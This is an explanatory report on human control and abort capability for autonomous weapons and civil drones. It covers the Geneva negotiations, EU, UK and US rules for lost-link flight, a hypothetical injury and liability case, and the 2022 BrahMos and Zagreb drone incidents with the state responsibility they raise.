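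Singapore thought Ireland's condition was impossible to meet, because keeping the capacity to act throughout the operation seemed to imply constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive in seconds and no human has time to intervene meaningfully. Finland was broadly content with the chair's text but suggested dropping the words about the whole operation, because it said every weapon has a point of no return after which nobody can abort the attack. It added that an autonomous weapon might do better than older weapons in this respect, since its software could call off the attack at any point.

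Israel and Türkiye objected to any wording that could be read as requiring continuous control. Israel argued that people can exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, and that the law governs the outcome rather than how an army reaches it. Türkiye wanted the text to say explicitly that it did not imply constant direct human control. It argued that human control is good policy but not yet customary law, and that a weapon whose communications are failing must still be able to defend itself, navigate and finish its mission.

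Almost nobody demanded continuous human control. Ireland's own text stated that it was not calling for this, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots said the same of its position. Sri Lanka came closest. It called for real-time control and objected that "indirect" control would allow machines to attack without active supervision, but it too was ready to look for a compromise.

Norway replied to Singapore that if the law requires a judgment at some moment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. When the law requires no new judgment, Norway said, they need no such ability. This answers the air-defence example well. A rocket that flies at 500 metres a second and appears on radar 5 kilometres away arrives in ten seconds, too soon for anyone to reconsider. But the battery that shoots it down may be active for weeks, and its crew can switch it off when a friendly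 helicopter approaches. Singapore was describing a single interception, whereas Ireland's condition covered the operation of the whole system.

The answer works less well for a weapon that searches alone for hours, because the crew needs some way to learn that circumstances have changed. A crew with an abort command but no video or scout can stop the weapon but has no way to judge whether it should. Ireland's condition would therefore have needed an accompanying rule about what the crew can see.

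Norway's answer is also affected by the old disagreement about when the law requires a new judgment. On the narrow reading of Article 57, a crew with no link has no further duty after launch, and so has no capacity to retain. Norway evidently reads the article more broadly, and its proposed wording would have put that reading into the text. That is probably the real reason several governments resisted it, since adding "where time allows" could have met objections about time and feasibility.

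The dispute narrowed during the week but did not quite end. On the morning of 3 September, the chair introduced a new draft and told the experts he had rewritten the paragraph in light of the previous evening's private talks, according to the United Nations record. By the afternoon India thought the passages on the human role were in good shape, while Pakistan, according to the United Nations transcript, still wanted work on the one about control. On 4 September, before joining the consensus, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the text should be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye presumably did not think the text alone ruled out that requirement.

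### Controlling the effects instead of the weapon

The ICRC took a position between the two camps. In its view, humanitarian law requires people to be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. The ICRC sees this requirement as a consequence of existing rules, not a new standard. The December draft follows the same principle and would ban any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

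This makes a control link one of several ways to limit a weapon's effects. If a weapon is sent for ten minutes over a fenced airfield to attack aircraft on the runway, its effects are predictable and an abort command would add little. If it is sent over a city for an afternoon, its effects are not predictable, so its users would need either a link or much tighter limits. On this approach, whether a person must be able to stop the weapon throughout its flight depends on how much the built-in limits already guarantee.

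The approach depends on the strength of the limits, which delegates were weakening at the same time. The December draft would have restricted the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon could make on its own. The chair then removed the limit on the number of attacks, reasoning that the "scale" of an operation already covered it. Norway wanted the limit restored, arguing that a weapon that must seek fresh authorisation after a set number of attacks stays close to what its commander intended. Türkiye welcomed the removal, arguing that nobody can sensibly fix such a number beforehand for several platforms working together. Italy doubted that the limit was an effective form of control and thought it might even encourage armies to field more of the weapons.

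The ICRC was more concerned about the type of target, and wanted the text to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by their nature, such as tanks or air-defence radars. A civilian lorry is a lawful target while it carries ammunition, but not once the driver has unloaded it. A weapon that searches for lorries may therefore find one after it has stopped being a lawful target, and nothing on the outside of the lorry will show the difference. Earlier drafts had contained this restriction, and restoring it would have removed many of the cases in which an override is most needed.

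China wanted to keep the limit on target types but had concerns about the limits on duration and area, because it thought different battles call for different methods. Russia went further at the preparatory meeting in September. It agreed that human control matters, but wanted each state to decide what form it should take.

### China's definition of an unstoppable weapon

In a position paper for the April 2018 talks, China listed five characteristics of the weapons that a new agreement should deal with, one of which was that nobody can terminate them once they have started. The weapons are also lethal, operate with no human intervention or control during their whole task, and kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets. Finally, they evolve by learning from their surroundings and go beyond what people expected of them.

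Making the impossibility of termination a defining feature has some merit. A tester can check whether a stop command works, but it is hard to test for "appropriate" judgment or "context-appropriate" control. The inability to stop it is also what worries people most about a machine that chooses whom to attack.

The definition is flawed because it covers only weapons that have all five characteristics. The Harpy lacks at least two, since it attacks only radars on its list and does not learn. A drone that hunts for lorries along a road, with no link and a fixed image library, would be outside the definition for the same reasons. So would a weapon that learned in flight and attacked any kind of target, as long as its crew had an abort command, even one that enemy jamming could block. A manufacturer could therefore escape the ban by adding a cheap receiver.

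China's definition would have changed almost nothing for an army that obeys the existing law, because it covers only weapons that kill regardless of their target, and the law of war already forbids those as indiscriminate. If being impossible to stop were enough on its own to ban a weapon that selects its own targets, the rule would cover the Harpy whenever it flew without a link. It would also need an exception for interceptors in their last seconds.

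China took an even milder position in 2026, asking for deactivation and self-destruction features only where needed. It also observed that some small weapons already shut themselves down when they lose their connection. Such weapons fail safely under jamming, which is a reason to require the feature rather than leave it optional. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China's approach keeps a rhetorical commitment to human control and leaves ample room for interpretation.

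### A switch that the weapon has to obey

All the versions of the deactivation clause assume that a weapon can be stopped if its specification includes a switch, which engineers would question. A stop command works only if the message arrives, the receiver accepts it as genuine, the software gives it priority over the mission, and the weapon has a safe way to stop.

Accepting the message is difficult because the weapon must also reject false stop commands from the enemy. It therefore has to check a code, and a strict check will reject a genuine command that noise has damaged. If jamming corrupts one bit in a hundred, for example, a 256-bit command arrives intact only about 8 per cent of the time. A crew sending it once a second would need about nine seconds for a better than even chance of success. Error-correcting codes improve this greatly, but a stronger jammer cancels the improvement.

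Priority depends on the software, which can mishandle it, as the Fire Scout's apparently did in 2010. Software that learns could also alter a weapon's mission settings in flight, including one that the stop command relies on, without anyone intending it. A separate measure in the December draft would bar weapons from significantly changing their mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation. Italy defended the measure in September as a restraint on systems that keep learning after activation. The United States called it problematic on practical and legal grounds.

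Engineers usually solve this by making the switch independent of the computer it is meant to overrule. A separate receiver can cut the fuel or disarm the fuse without going through the mission software, much as the destruct system on a test missile does. The clause could have required this independence, a test under jamming, and a maximum failure rate like the one the mines protocol sets for self-destruction. Inspectors would then have had much more specific requirements to check than the word "can".

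Stopping a weapon does not make it harmless, because a drone whose engine stops over a town still falls on the town with its explosive on board. The second American proposal addressed this better than a clause about deactivation alone, because it also mentioned redirecting the attack.

### Two more years

The experts' report went to a review conference in Geneva, which met for five days and ended early on Saturday, 21 November. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states wanted to start negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to begin negotiations, but majority support was not enough because the conference decided by consensus.

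The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference settled on "develop" as a compromise because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

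Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

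From 2024 to 2026 the experts could only collect elements for an instrument, but under the new mandate they are supposed to write it. The rule that blocked negotiations in November will still apply in 2028, however, and Türkiye said in September that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as the governments that banned anti-personnel mines did in 1997. They could then require a working stop command in their own words. The United States and Russia never joined the mines treaty, and there is little reason to think they would join this one.

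## Civil drones in Europe and the United States: rules for flight without a pilot who can intervene

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), the EU's main set of rules for flying drones, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft operates "without the remote pilot being able to intervene".

The Pentagon's definitions depend on who selected the target, while the European definition depends on whether a person can intervene during the flight. A civil drone flying to a stored address without a link is therefore autonomous in European law, even if a person planned the route carefully. A drone flown entirely by software is not autonomous as long as somebody can still change its course.

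The UK kept this definition when it left the EU. In *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommends keeping it. The report notes that the definition makes it hard for a flight to count as autonomous and easy for a person to count as a remote pilot. Someone who only watches a screen but could override the software is a remote pilot, with a remote pilot's duties.

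Guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, classifies an automatic return home after the link fails as an emergency procedure, not an autonomous operation. Read literally, the definition of autonomous operation would include every flight that loses its link.

A harder case is a drone whose daily route crosses a valley with no mobile coverage for ten minutes. The operator knows before take-off that nobody will be able to intervene during the crossing, so it looks more like a planned autonomous phase than an emergency. The Law Commission found that the UK regulation does not address switching between piloted and autonomous phases. If the government decides to allow such switching, the commission wants rules specifying who is responsible before, during and after it.

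### Three categories of flight in Europe

The EU regulation sorts flights by risk.

| Category | Flights it covers | Permission | May a drone fly with nobody able to intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Under 25 kg, up to 120 metres high, in the pilot's sight | None | No |
| Specific | Flights that break one of the open category's limits | Authorisation after a risk assessment, or a declaration for some standard flights | Yes, with authorisation |
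| Certified | Flights with passengers, over crowds, or with high-risk dangerous goods | Certificates for the aircraft and the operator | Not ruled out, but detailed rules are missing |

In the open category, the operator must name a remote pilot for every flight. The pilot must keep the drone in sight and, except when the link is lost, be able to control it. These duties rule out autonomous flight, but the pilot may let the drone follow them by itself at up to 50 metres. The category also forbids dropping anything, so a company that lowers parcels into gardens will probably need the specific category even for a short flight.

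In the specific category, the operator describes the flight, the ground below it, other air traffic and the planned precautions, and the national authority decides whether those precautions are good enough. The operator must then name a pilot or, for an autonomous flight, assign the pilot's tasks to somebody else. Those tasks include avoiding crewed aircraft and ending the flight if it endangers people.

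The Law Commission thinks this allocation makes little sense. A company can give an employee the task of avoiding a helicopter, but the employee can't carry it out without a link to the aircraft. The commission would instead require operators to use an aircraft that can perform these tasks by itself. That is a clear improvement, because a regulator can test an aircraft's ability to avoid a helicopter, while naming an employee on a form doesn't show that the task can be done. But no machine or human pilot could meet the commission's proposed requirement to avoid "any risk of collision".

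Two provisions reduce the paperwork. For standard flights, the operator can file a declaration instead of waiting for an authorisation. The first type of standard flight requires a pilot who watches one drone at a time and can control it, so it does not help a company that wants to fly autonomously. Companies with good safety management can also get a certificate, which can allow them to authorise their own flights within agreed terms. If those terms covered autonomous flights, nobody outside the company would have to examine each one.

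### What must happen when the link fails

European rules treat a lost link as a failure the operator should have planned for. The stored routine that the aircraft then follows is usually a simpler version of the military one. The rules deal less with this routine than with where the aircraft can end up.

For the standard flight in sight of the pilot, the operator draws three areas on the map:

1. The drone flies inside a planned area.
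2. Around that lies a strip at least 10 metres wide. If the drone seems likely to stray into it, the pilot starts the procedures for abnormal situations.
3. Beyond the strip is a buffer. If the drone might cross into it, the pilot must end the flight.

The operator must keep everybody out of all three areas except people who know the risks and have agreed to be there. For a drone of up to 10 kilograms flying at 120 metres, the buffer is at least 25 metres wide. A drone that loses all power at that height takes about five seconds to fall, so at the scenario's speed limit of 5 metres a second it would drift about 25 metres sideways. A delivery drone cruising at 25 metres a second could travel about 125 metres, ignoring air resistance, so nobody can fence off its whole route, and delivery flights depend much more on the aircraft's own behaviour.

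The companion regulation on drone design, 2019/945, requires several classes of drone to respond to a lost link by recovering it or by ending the flight in a way that reduces the danger to people. The class built for the standard flight must also have a way to end the flight that works independently of the autopilot and forces the drone down. The Geneva drafts on autonomous weapons never required such an independent mechanism.

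For all flights in the specific category, the operator must use a drone designed so that a possible failure will not take it outside its permitted airspace or kill anyone. Engineers cannot guarantee this, so authorities work with probabilities. The *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), published by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes the usual method, which sets a maximum rate at which an operator may lose control and requires stricter precautions the lower that rate is. The goal is no more than one mid-air collision per billion flight hours in controlled airspace and no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

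A rough calculation shows how reliable the stored routine must be. If a crashing drone kills anyone within an area of 10 square metres, and 1,000 people per square kilometre are outdoors below it, each crash kills 0.01 people on average. To meet the target for people on the ground, the operator may then lose control only once in 10,000 hours. If the link drops once every 100 hours, the routine has to work at least 99 times in 100, even if nothing else goes wrong. Over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, the operator could lose control once every 100 hours, so the flights would meet the target even if the routine failed every time.

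### The American rules for one pilot and one drone

The United States has no equivalent of the European autonomous category. Since 2016, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules has governed most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). Each flight has a remote pilot in command with an FAA certificate, who must be able to direct the aircraft so that it complies with the rules. The pilot normally keeps the drone in sight and controls only one at a time.

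Part 107 also makes the pilot responsible for the danger of a lost link. The pilot must make sure that the drone will pose no undue hazard to people, property or other aircraft if control fails "for any reason". This rule gives pilots much less guidance than Europe's buffers do.

A company that wants to fly beyond the pilot's sight has to ask the FAA for a waiver, and companies delivering parcels over such distances generally need an air carrier certificate as well. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) calls the waiver system cumbersome. (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight".)

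On 7 August 2025, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration proposed replacing these waivers with Part 108, which would sit beside Part 107 and give companies a standard route to flying beyond sight. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, operators would need approval for the area they fly in and would normally stay below 400 feet (about 120 metres). Companies with a full certificate could use larger aircraft and bigger fleets, and fly over people more freely.

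The proposal has no remote pilot. The aircraft flies itself, and the company appoints an operations supervisor, who answers for the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who watch the flights. If something goes wrong while the link works, a coordinator can intervene by giving simple commands, but not by steering. On the Law Commission's reading of the European definition, that coordinator would be a remote pilot and the flight would not be autonomous, though Americans might well describe it that way.

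The greater change is that the proposal would shift duties from the pilot to the company. Under Part 107, the FAA can suspend the certificate of a pilot who makes a mistake. Under the proposal, coordinators would not need a pilot's certificate, and the company would have to make sure they were competent. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists the company's other duties, including training staff, checking they are fit for duty, keeping detailed records and protecting its systems against cyber attacks. Some staff would also need a government security check.

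Holding the company responsible suits the way these flights go wrong. If a coordinator watching thirty drones misses a warning on one, the company that chose to assign thirty is more to blame than the coordinator. The drawback is that an investigator can ask a pilot directly what he or she saw and did, but may have to piece together a company's answer from its training manual, its software settings and several people's shifts.

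The proposal would also create a new Part 146 to regulate outside companies that supply services to drone operators. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones, except near airports or over the most densely populated areas. The pilots of those aircraft would then share responsibility for avoiding collisions.

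### Where Part 108 stands

The FAA has not yet published the final rule. On 10 July 2026 the agency sent it to the White House office that reviews federal regulations, without making its content public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The office was still reviewing it at the start of December.

The FAA has missed at least one deadline for these rules. An order by President Trump in June 2025 gave it 240 days. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* counts from the order, which gives 1 February 2026, while DLA Piper counted from the proposal and arrived at 2 April. Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 in a 2024 law.

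A government shutdown caused part of the delay. The FAA also reopened public comments in January 2026 to ask how drones and crewed aircraft should detect each other. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Transportation Department, said the secretary wanted to avoid tying the rules to technology that might soon be out of date. He also said the published proposal "is very much what's coming". If he is right, the final rule will keep the flight coordinator, but its wording on when a coordinator must be able to act could still change. Until the rule takes effect, companies have to keep using Part 107, waivers and air carrier certificates.

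### International airspace

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standards for flights between countries. Its founding treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention, forbids flying a pilotless aircraft over another country without that country's special permission. In a 2011 circular on uncrewed aircraft, ICAO judged that only remotely piloted aircraft could join international traffic in the foreseeable future, and it did not cover aircraft that nobody can manage in real time.

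ICAO's newer standards take the same approach. According to the Law Commission, two sets were due to apply from 26 November 2026. One covers the airworthiness of remotely piloted aircraft, and the other covers their operation, with requirements for avoiding other aircraft, for emergencies, and for establishing, assuring and ending the control link. They regulate the link as part of the aircraft system, like an engine. ICAO has no comparable standards for aircraft that fly with nobody able to intervene.

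A country can still allow autonomous flights in its own airspace, as EU members can in the specific category. Crossing a border is harder, because the other country has to agree and has no international standard to check the aircraft against. EU members use a simplified procedure among themselves, in which the second country confirms that the operator's precautions suit local conditions.

The Law Commission doesn't expect autonomous flights in the medium term, or approval of the most advanced AI in aircraft for at least a decade. Software may well be able to fly safely much sooner, so the pace will probably depend on how quickly regulators can gather evidence of its safety.

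### A delivery drone injures someone

In a hypothetical case, a 12-kilogram drone is carrying a parcel over a suburb, six kilometres from its depot, when the mobile phone network it uses for its control link goes down. The drone waits, fails to reconnect and flies to the emergency landing place stored on board, a strip of grass beside a car park. A street market has opened there since anyone last checked the site. The drone lands on a shopper and breaks her shoulder, which costs her €40,000 in treatment and lost earnings.

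Nobody could intervene, and the drone did exactly what its stored instructions required.

The EU drone regulation leaves liability to other laws, so national law decides the shopper's claim against the company that flew the drone. In Germany and France the operator is strictly liable, meaning it has to pay without any proof of fault. The shopper only has to show that the drone hit her, and the company's insurer will normally pay. The drone regulation requires insurance only where other laws do, but a separate EU regulation obliges commercial aircraft operators to insure against injuring people on the ground.

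The result is the same in England. The Law Commission says that an aircraft's owner, or a company that leases it long term, is strictly liable for damage on the ground, and it expects this rule to work equally well for drones. Under section 76 of the *Civil Aviation Act 1982*, landowners can't sue over ordinary flights at a reasonable height, and in return the owner pays for whatever the aircraft damages.

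A minority of American states, including New Jersey, hold aircraft owners strictly liable. In the others, the shopper would usually have to prove that somebody was careless. She could reasonably argue that the company should have checked the landing site more often, and a breach of the FAA's rules would help her case. But if the company had inspected the site that morning, she might recover nothing. Part 108 would not change the basis of her claim, though the records it requires would show her lawyers when someone last checked the site.

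A remote pilot is generally liable only for his or her own carelessness, and an employer is usually liable for an employee's. This pilot could do nothing once the network failed, but a court might still blame a pilot who had approved the flight with an outdated landing place, just as planners can be at fault for a missile that nobody can recall.

In the EU, the shopper could instead sue the drone's maker under the new product liability directive, 2024/2853. The maker is liable without fault for injuries caused by a defective product, and software counts as a product. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and older drones stay under a directive from 1985.

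Under both directives, a maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence for certain defects that arise while the maker still controls the product, including defects in software updates and the absence of an update needed to keep the product safe. A maker that can supply updates counts as being in control. If the maker supplied the drone's list of landing places as a monthly update and then stopped, it could be liable for a defect that appeared years after the sale.

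The directive also requires a court to presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. This presumption would probably apply to a drone sold without the lost-link response that its class requires. This drone had the required response, so the shopper would have to argue that people are entitled to expect a drone to check for people below before landing. That is a good argument if cameras that can do this are common.

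American states also allow claims over defective products. When the defect is in the design rather than the manufacturing, the injured person often has to show that a reasonable, safer design was available, which usually requires an expensive expert witness.

The phone company that provides the link is the least likely to pay compensation, even though the failure began with its network. The new EU directive treats some digital services as parts of a product, such as a supply of traffic data to a navigation system, but its preamble excludes internet access. It adds that a product may be defective if it relies on internet access and becomes unsafe when the connection drops. The burden therefore falls on whoever designed the drone's response to a lost connection. The drone company might recover something from the phone company under its contract, though these contracts usually limit compensation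 for outages.

| Who | Germany and France | England | Most American states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator or owner | Pays without proof of fault | Pays without proof of fault | Pays if careless |
| Pilot | Pays only if careless | Pays only if careless | Pays only if careless |
| Manufacturer | Pays if the drone is defective | Pays if the drone is defective | Pays if defective, often with proof of a safer design |
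| Link provider | Pays only if careless or under a contract | Pays only if careless or under a contract | Pays only if careless or under a contract |

The law firm Weightmans points out that strict liability for operators does not rule out later disputes with suppliers and producers. The drone company or its insurer could sue the maker to recover what it paid the shopper.

Strict liability departs from one premise of the argument for a permanent override, that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could affect. The European operator pays although nobody could affect the landing, because it chose to fly over the suburb, earns money from doing so and can buy insurance. This seems fair as long as the operator owes only money and courts punish only people who were at fault. Strict liability also gives the operator a financial reason to add a backup link or a downward-facing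 camera whenever that costs less than the injuries it would prevent. But it works only if the operator has money or insurance, and one that exists mainly on paper may have neither.

### The Law Commission's remaining proposals

The commission thinks strict liability will continue to work for people on the ground, but is less sure about claims against manufacturers. As aircraft automate more of the pilot's work, injured people may increasingly want to sue whoever wrote the software. English product liability law dates from 1987, and the commission began a separate review of it in 2025.

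It also recommends requiring companies that supply traffic management to drones to cover their own liability and agree with one another in advance on how to share it. Autonomous drones would have to carry flight data recorders. In a case like the shopper's, a recorder would show when the link failed and what the drone did next.

Some of the proposals deal with lost links on aircraft that carry passengers. The remote pilot of an air taxi would be legally able to authorise somebody on board to restrain a violent passenger. If the pilot could not be reached, cabin crew could act without authorisation, and so could another passenger if safety immediately required it. The commission also wants hijacking law to cover anyone who seizes an aircraft electronically from the ground, the civil version of the takeover that worried General Power.

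The Law Commission published the report on 20 May 2026. Its recommendations have no legal force unless the government acts on them. The government was due to give an interim response within six months, but it appears not to have published one by early December. Its full response, stating which recommendations it accepts, is due by May 2027.

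## A missile in Pakistan and a drone in Zagreb, 2022: who answers when nobody could intervene

A European company whose delivery drone injures somebody usually has to pay, whatever caused the accident. When a military drone or missile comes down in the wrong country, there is usually no insurer and no obvious court, so much depends on what governments choose to admit. On consecutive days in March 2022, an Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan and a Soviet-built drone crashed in Zagreb. Nobody seems to have been able to steer or stop either. Within two days India admitted the missile was its own, and it later dismissed three officers. Nobody has admitted launching the drone.

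### The missile that landed near Mian Channu

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile with no warhead. The BrahMos, developed by India and Russia, is supersonic and has a range of 300 to 500 kilometres (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). The missile landed about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan and damaged a wall in a residential area, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022), which mentions no injuries.

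Pakistani officers quoted in The Wire's *India Needs to Come Clean on Accidental Firing of Missile* said the missile abruptly changed course towards Pakistan and spent about three and a half minutes there, half its flight. A sharp turn suggests it was following a stored route. India has not publicly explained why a missile under inspection would have held a route into Pakistan.

India first commented on 11 March, after Pakistan had announced the intrusion. DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) quotes the defence ministry as blaming a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. Rediff's *India's missile system highly safe, secure* (2022) reports that the defence minister told Parliament on 15 March that the missile system was very reliable and that the government was reviewing its procedures. In August the air force instead blamed three officers for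 departing from standard procedure. ThePrint (2022) reports that the government dismissed all three, including the group captain who commanded the missile unit.

More details emerged because one of the three, engineering officer Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in court. The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan* describes the air force's reply. A road convoy carrying missiles was due to move as part of an inspection, but its commander failed to make sure that crews had unplugged the missiles' "combat connectors" from a junction box on the launcher. The launcher's commander then fired a missile, and the crew, who knew the connectors were still in place, "failed to intervene".

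Sharma disputes this. According to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024), he told the court that the written procedure did not make clear who should disconnect the missiles after a health check. He also said the commanding officer had briefed the team on a one-missile mission, then changed it to a three-missile demonstration for a visiting air commodore without telling Sharma. His petition accuses the air commodore and a squadron leader of overriding on-screen safety messages, including a red warning about firing a live weapon. The air force calls the allegations against the air commodore conjecture.

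Neither account explains why anyone gave the launch command. The crew may have believed they were rehearsing a launch with disconnected missiles, which would explain why they ignored a warning, but that is a guess.

India told the court that its own loss from the accident was 249 million rupees, about $3.3 million at the time. In August, Pakistan did not ask for money, but it repeated its demand for a joint investigation and complained that India had evaded its questions (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident*, 2022).

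One of those questions, listed in Dawn's *Why did India fail to immediately inform about accidental missile launch*, was whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism. Such a mechanism would have been unusually well suited to this accident. Frankel's proposed destruct link for nuclear missiles depends on distant officials working out whether a launch was legitimate, but the people beside this launcher presumably knew at once that it was a mistake. If the Pakistani timings are right, they would have had roughly three and a half minutes to use it before the missile crossed the border.

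### The drone that fell in Zagreb

The Tupolev Tu-141 is a Soviet jet-powered reconnaissance drone that entered service in the 1970s. Its crew loads a route before launch, and the drone lands by parachute at the end of the flight. One entered Croatia from Hungary at 22:57 on 10 March 2022 and crashed in Zagreb at 23:04, according to the Croatian Ministry of Defence's *Minister Banožić and Admiral Hranj on the crash* (2022). At the Croatian government's reported speed of 700 kilometres an hour, it covered about 80 kilometres in those seven minutes.

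The drone that crashed in Zagreb weighed more than six tonnes and came down beside a student residence that housed 4,500 people, according to SpaceWar's *Drone that crashed in Zagreb carried a bomb* (2022). Nobody was hurt. The crash damaged nearly 100 vehicles according to that report, which came from the news agency AFP, or about 40 according to TribLive, which used Associated Press reporting.

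Croatian investigators presented their findings that April. According to N1's *Prosecutor's office* (2022), the drone had been in good condition, but its main parachute was not fully connected, so the drone released it and fell. The fuel left, the distance flown and other settings determine when the drone starts its automatic landing. It may therefore have missed a turn and flown on until one of those conditions triggered the landing, although the investigators did not say so. The crash had damaged the flight recorder too badly for them to read it.

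Investigators also found 47 bomb fragments and a fuse with Cyrillic markings. Somebody had fitted the reconnaissance drone with an aerial bomb containing an explosive the laboratory could not identify. NATO's secretary-general had said the drone was unarmed, but the physical evidence is much stronger than his statement.

The evidence suggests that the Zagreb drone belonged to Ukraine but does not prove it. Hungary said that radar had detected the drone over Ukraine before it crossed Romania and Hungary, according to Euronews (2022). Somebody had also painted yellow and blue, Ukraine's colours, over a red star on the wing. RFE/RL reports that Ukraine and Russia both denied launching the drone and accused each other.

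In November 2024, shortly after a NATO official called the crash a technical accident and said that Croatia had "all the information", Croatia's prime minister, Andrej Plenković, denied that Croatia had this information. He said that Ukraine had never answered his government's questions, according to N1's *Prime Minister says Croatia never received a response from Ukraine* (2024). As long as nobody admits owning the drone, neither Croatia nor the owners of the wrecked cars have a foreign government from which to claim compensation.

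Croatia could have had more than seven minutes. The drone had already crossed two other NATO countries, but according to the Croatian government, Plenković said that nobody had warned Croatia before it arrived.

### Strays since 2022

That November, a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile hit a farm at Przewodów, eight kilometres inside Poland, and killed two people. Drones then became a much more common problem as both sides in the war launched more of them and jammed more heavily.

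On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot down several. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus said the drones had strayed because of jamming. Poland's government called the incursion deliberate, citing the number of drones. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because one jammer or spoofer can mislead a whole group. The routes stored in the recovered drones would be better evidence, since a drone that strayed because of jamming would still have a route that never enters Poland.

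Poland's own defence probably caused the worst known damage that night, to a house in the village of Wyryki. The newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that an AMRAAM missile from a Polish F-16 had lost its guidance and hit the roof without exploding. Prime Minister Donald Tusk replied that Russia bore all the responsibility. He had a point about who started it, but Poland's air force chose to fire over an inhabited area with a missile that nobody could recall.

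Jamming of Ukrainian drones has often been the likely cause of drone crashes in the Baltic states. After a drone crashed in a field in southern Estonia in August 2025, Estonian security officials thought Russian jamming had probably pushed a Ukrainian drone off course on its way to a target in Russia. More drones came down in the Baltic states and Finland in spring 2026, during Ukrainian attacks on Russian ports on the Gulf of Finland, and officials mostly gave the same explanation.

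Loitering munitions can also hit places their crews did not intend, as India found during its fighting with Pakistan in May 2025. According to The Free Press Journal's *Indian Drone Accidentally Hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills During Operation Sindoor*, General Anil Chauhan, a former head of India's armed forces, said that Indian forces had sent loitering munitions to look for radars. One found none before its flying time ran out, and it struck the Kirana Hills, which many people associate with Pakistan's nuclear programme and which India says it never meant to attack. Chauhan gave this explanation more than a year later, long after Pakistan, a nuclear-armed opponent, would have needed it.

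### The state

Under international law, a state is responsible for its wrongful acts, meaning conduct that breaches an international obligation. The rules are usually cited from a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily. Whether a breach must be intentional depends on the obligation, and a state can generally breach the duty to stay out of another country's airspace without meaning to.

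The conduct of soldiers on duty counts as the state's conduct even when they disobey orders. India could dismiss the three officers for breaking procedure, but it could not use their disobedience to avoid responsibility to Pakistan.

A state can sometimes plead *force majeure*, meaning that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply. A storm that blows a military aircraft across a border is a standard example. The plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state had accepted the risk.

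India first blamed a "technical malfunction", which sounds a little like an event beyond the state's control, although a state also answers for maintaining its missiles. It later blamed its officers. When a crew leaves the connectors plugged in and fires, that is plainly the state's own conduct, so India gave up whatever excuse it had, though it seems never to have pleaded one.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an enemy jams the drone. If Russian jammers push a Ukrainian drone into Estonia, Ukraine can say that it sent the drone elsewhere and could not overcome the jamming. Estonia can reply that by 2025 everybody knew that drones near Russia's border lose their way, so an army that chose a route close to Estonia helped cause the intrusion. Estonia's argument gets stronger with each stray drone, because after several an operator has to choose different routes or fit navigation that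 does not rely on satellites. Russia may also have to answer to Estonia if it knew that its signals were sending armed drones across the border, though that would be difficult to prove.

The articles leave open whether a state with a valid excuse must still pay for material damage, so Ukraine might have a good defence and still owe compensation. A state without an excuse must make full reparation, which can include money, an apology, or both. India expressed regret, which was a partial apology, but refused the joint investigation that Pakistan wanted most.

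### The commander

Under the rule of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit if the commander knew, or had reason to know, about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains Article 57, and the statute of the International Criminal Court both include versions of the rule.

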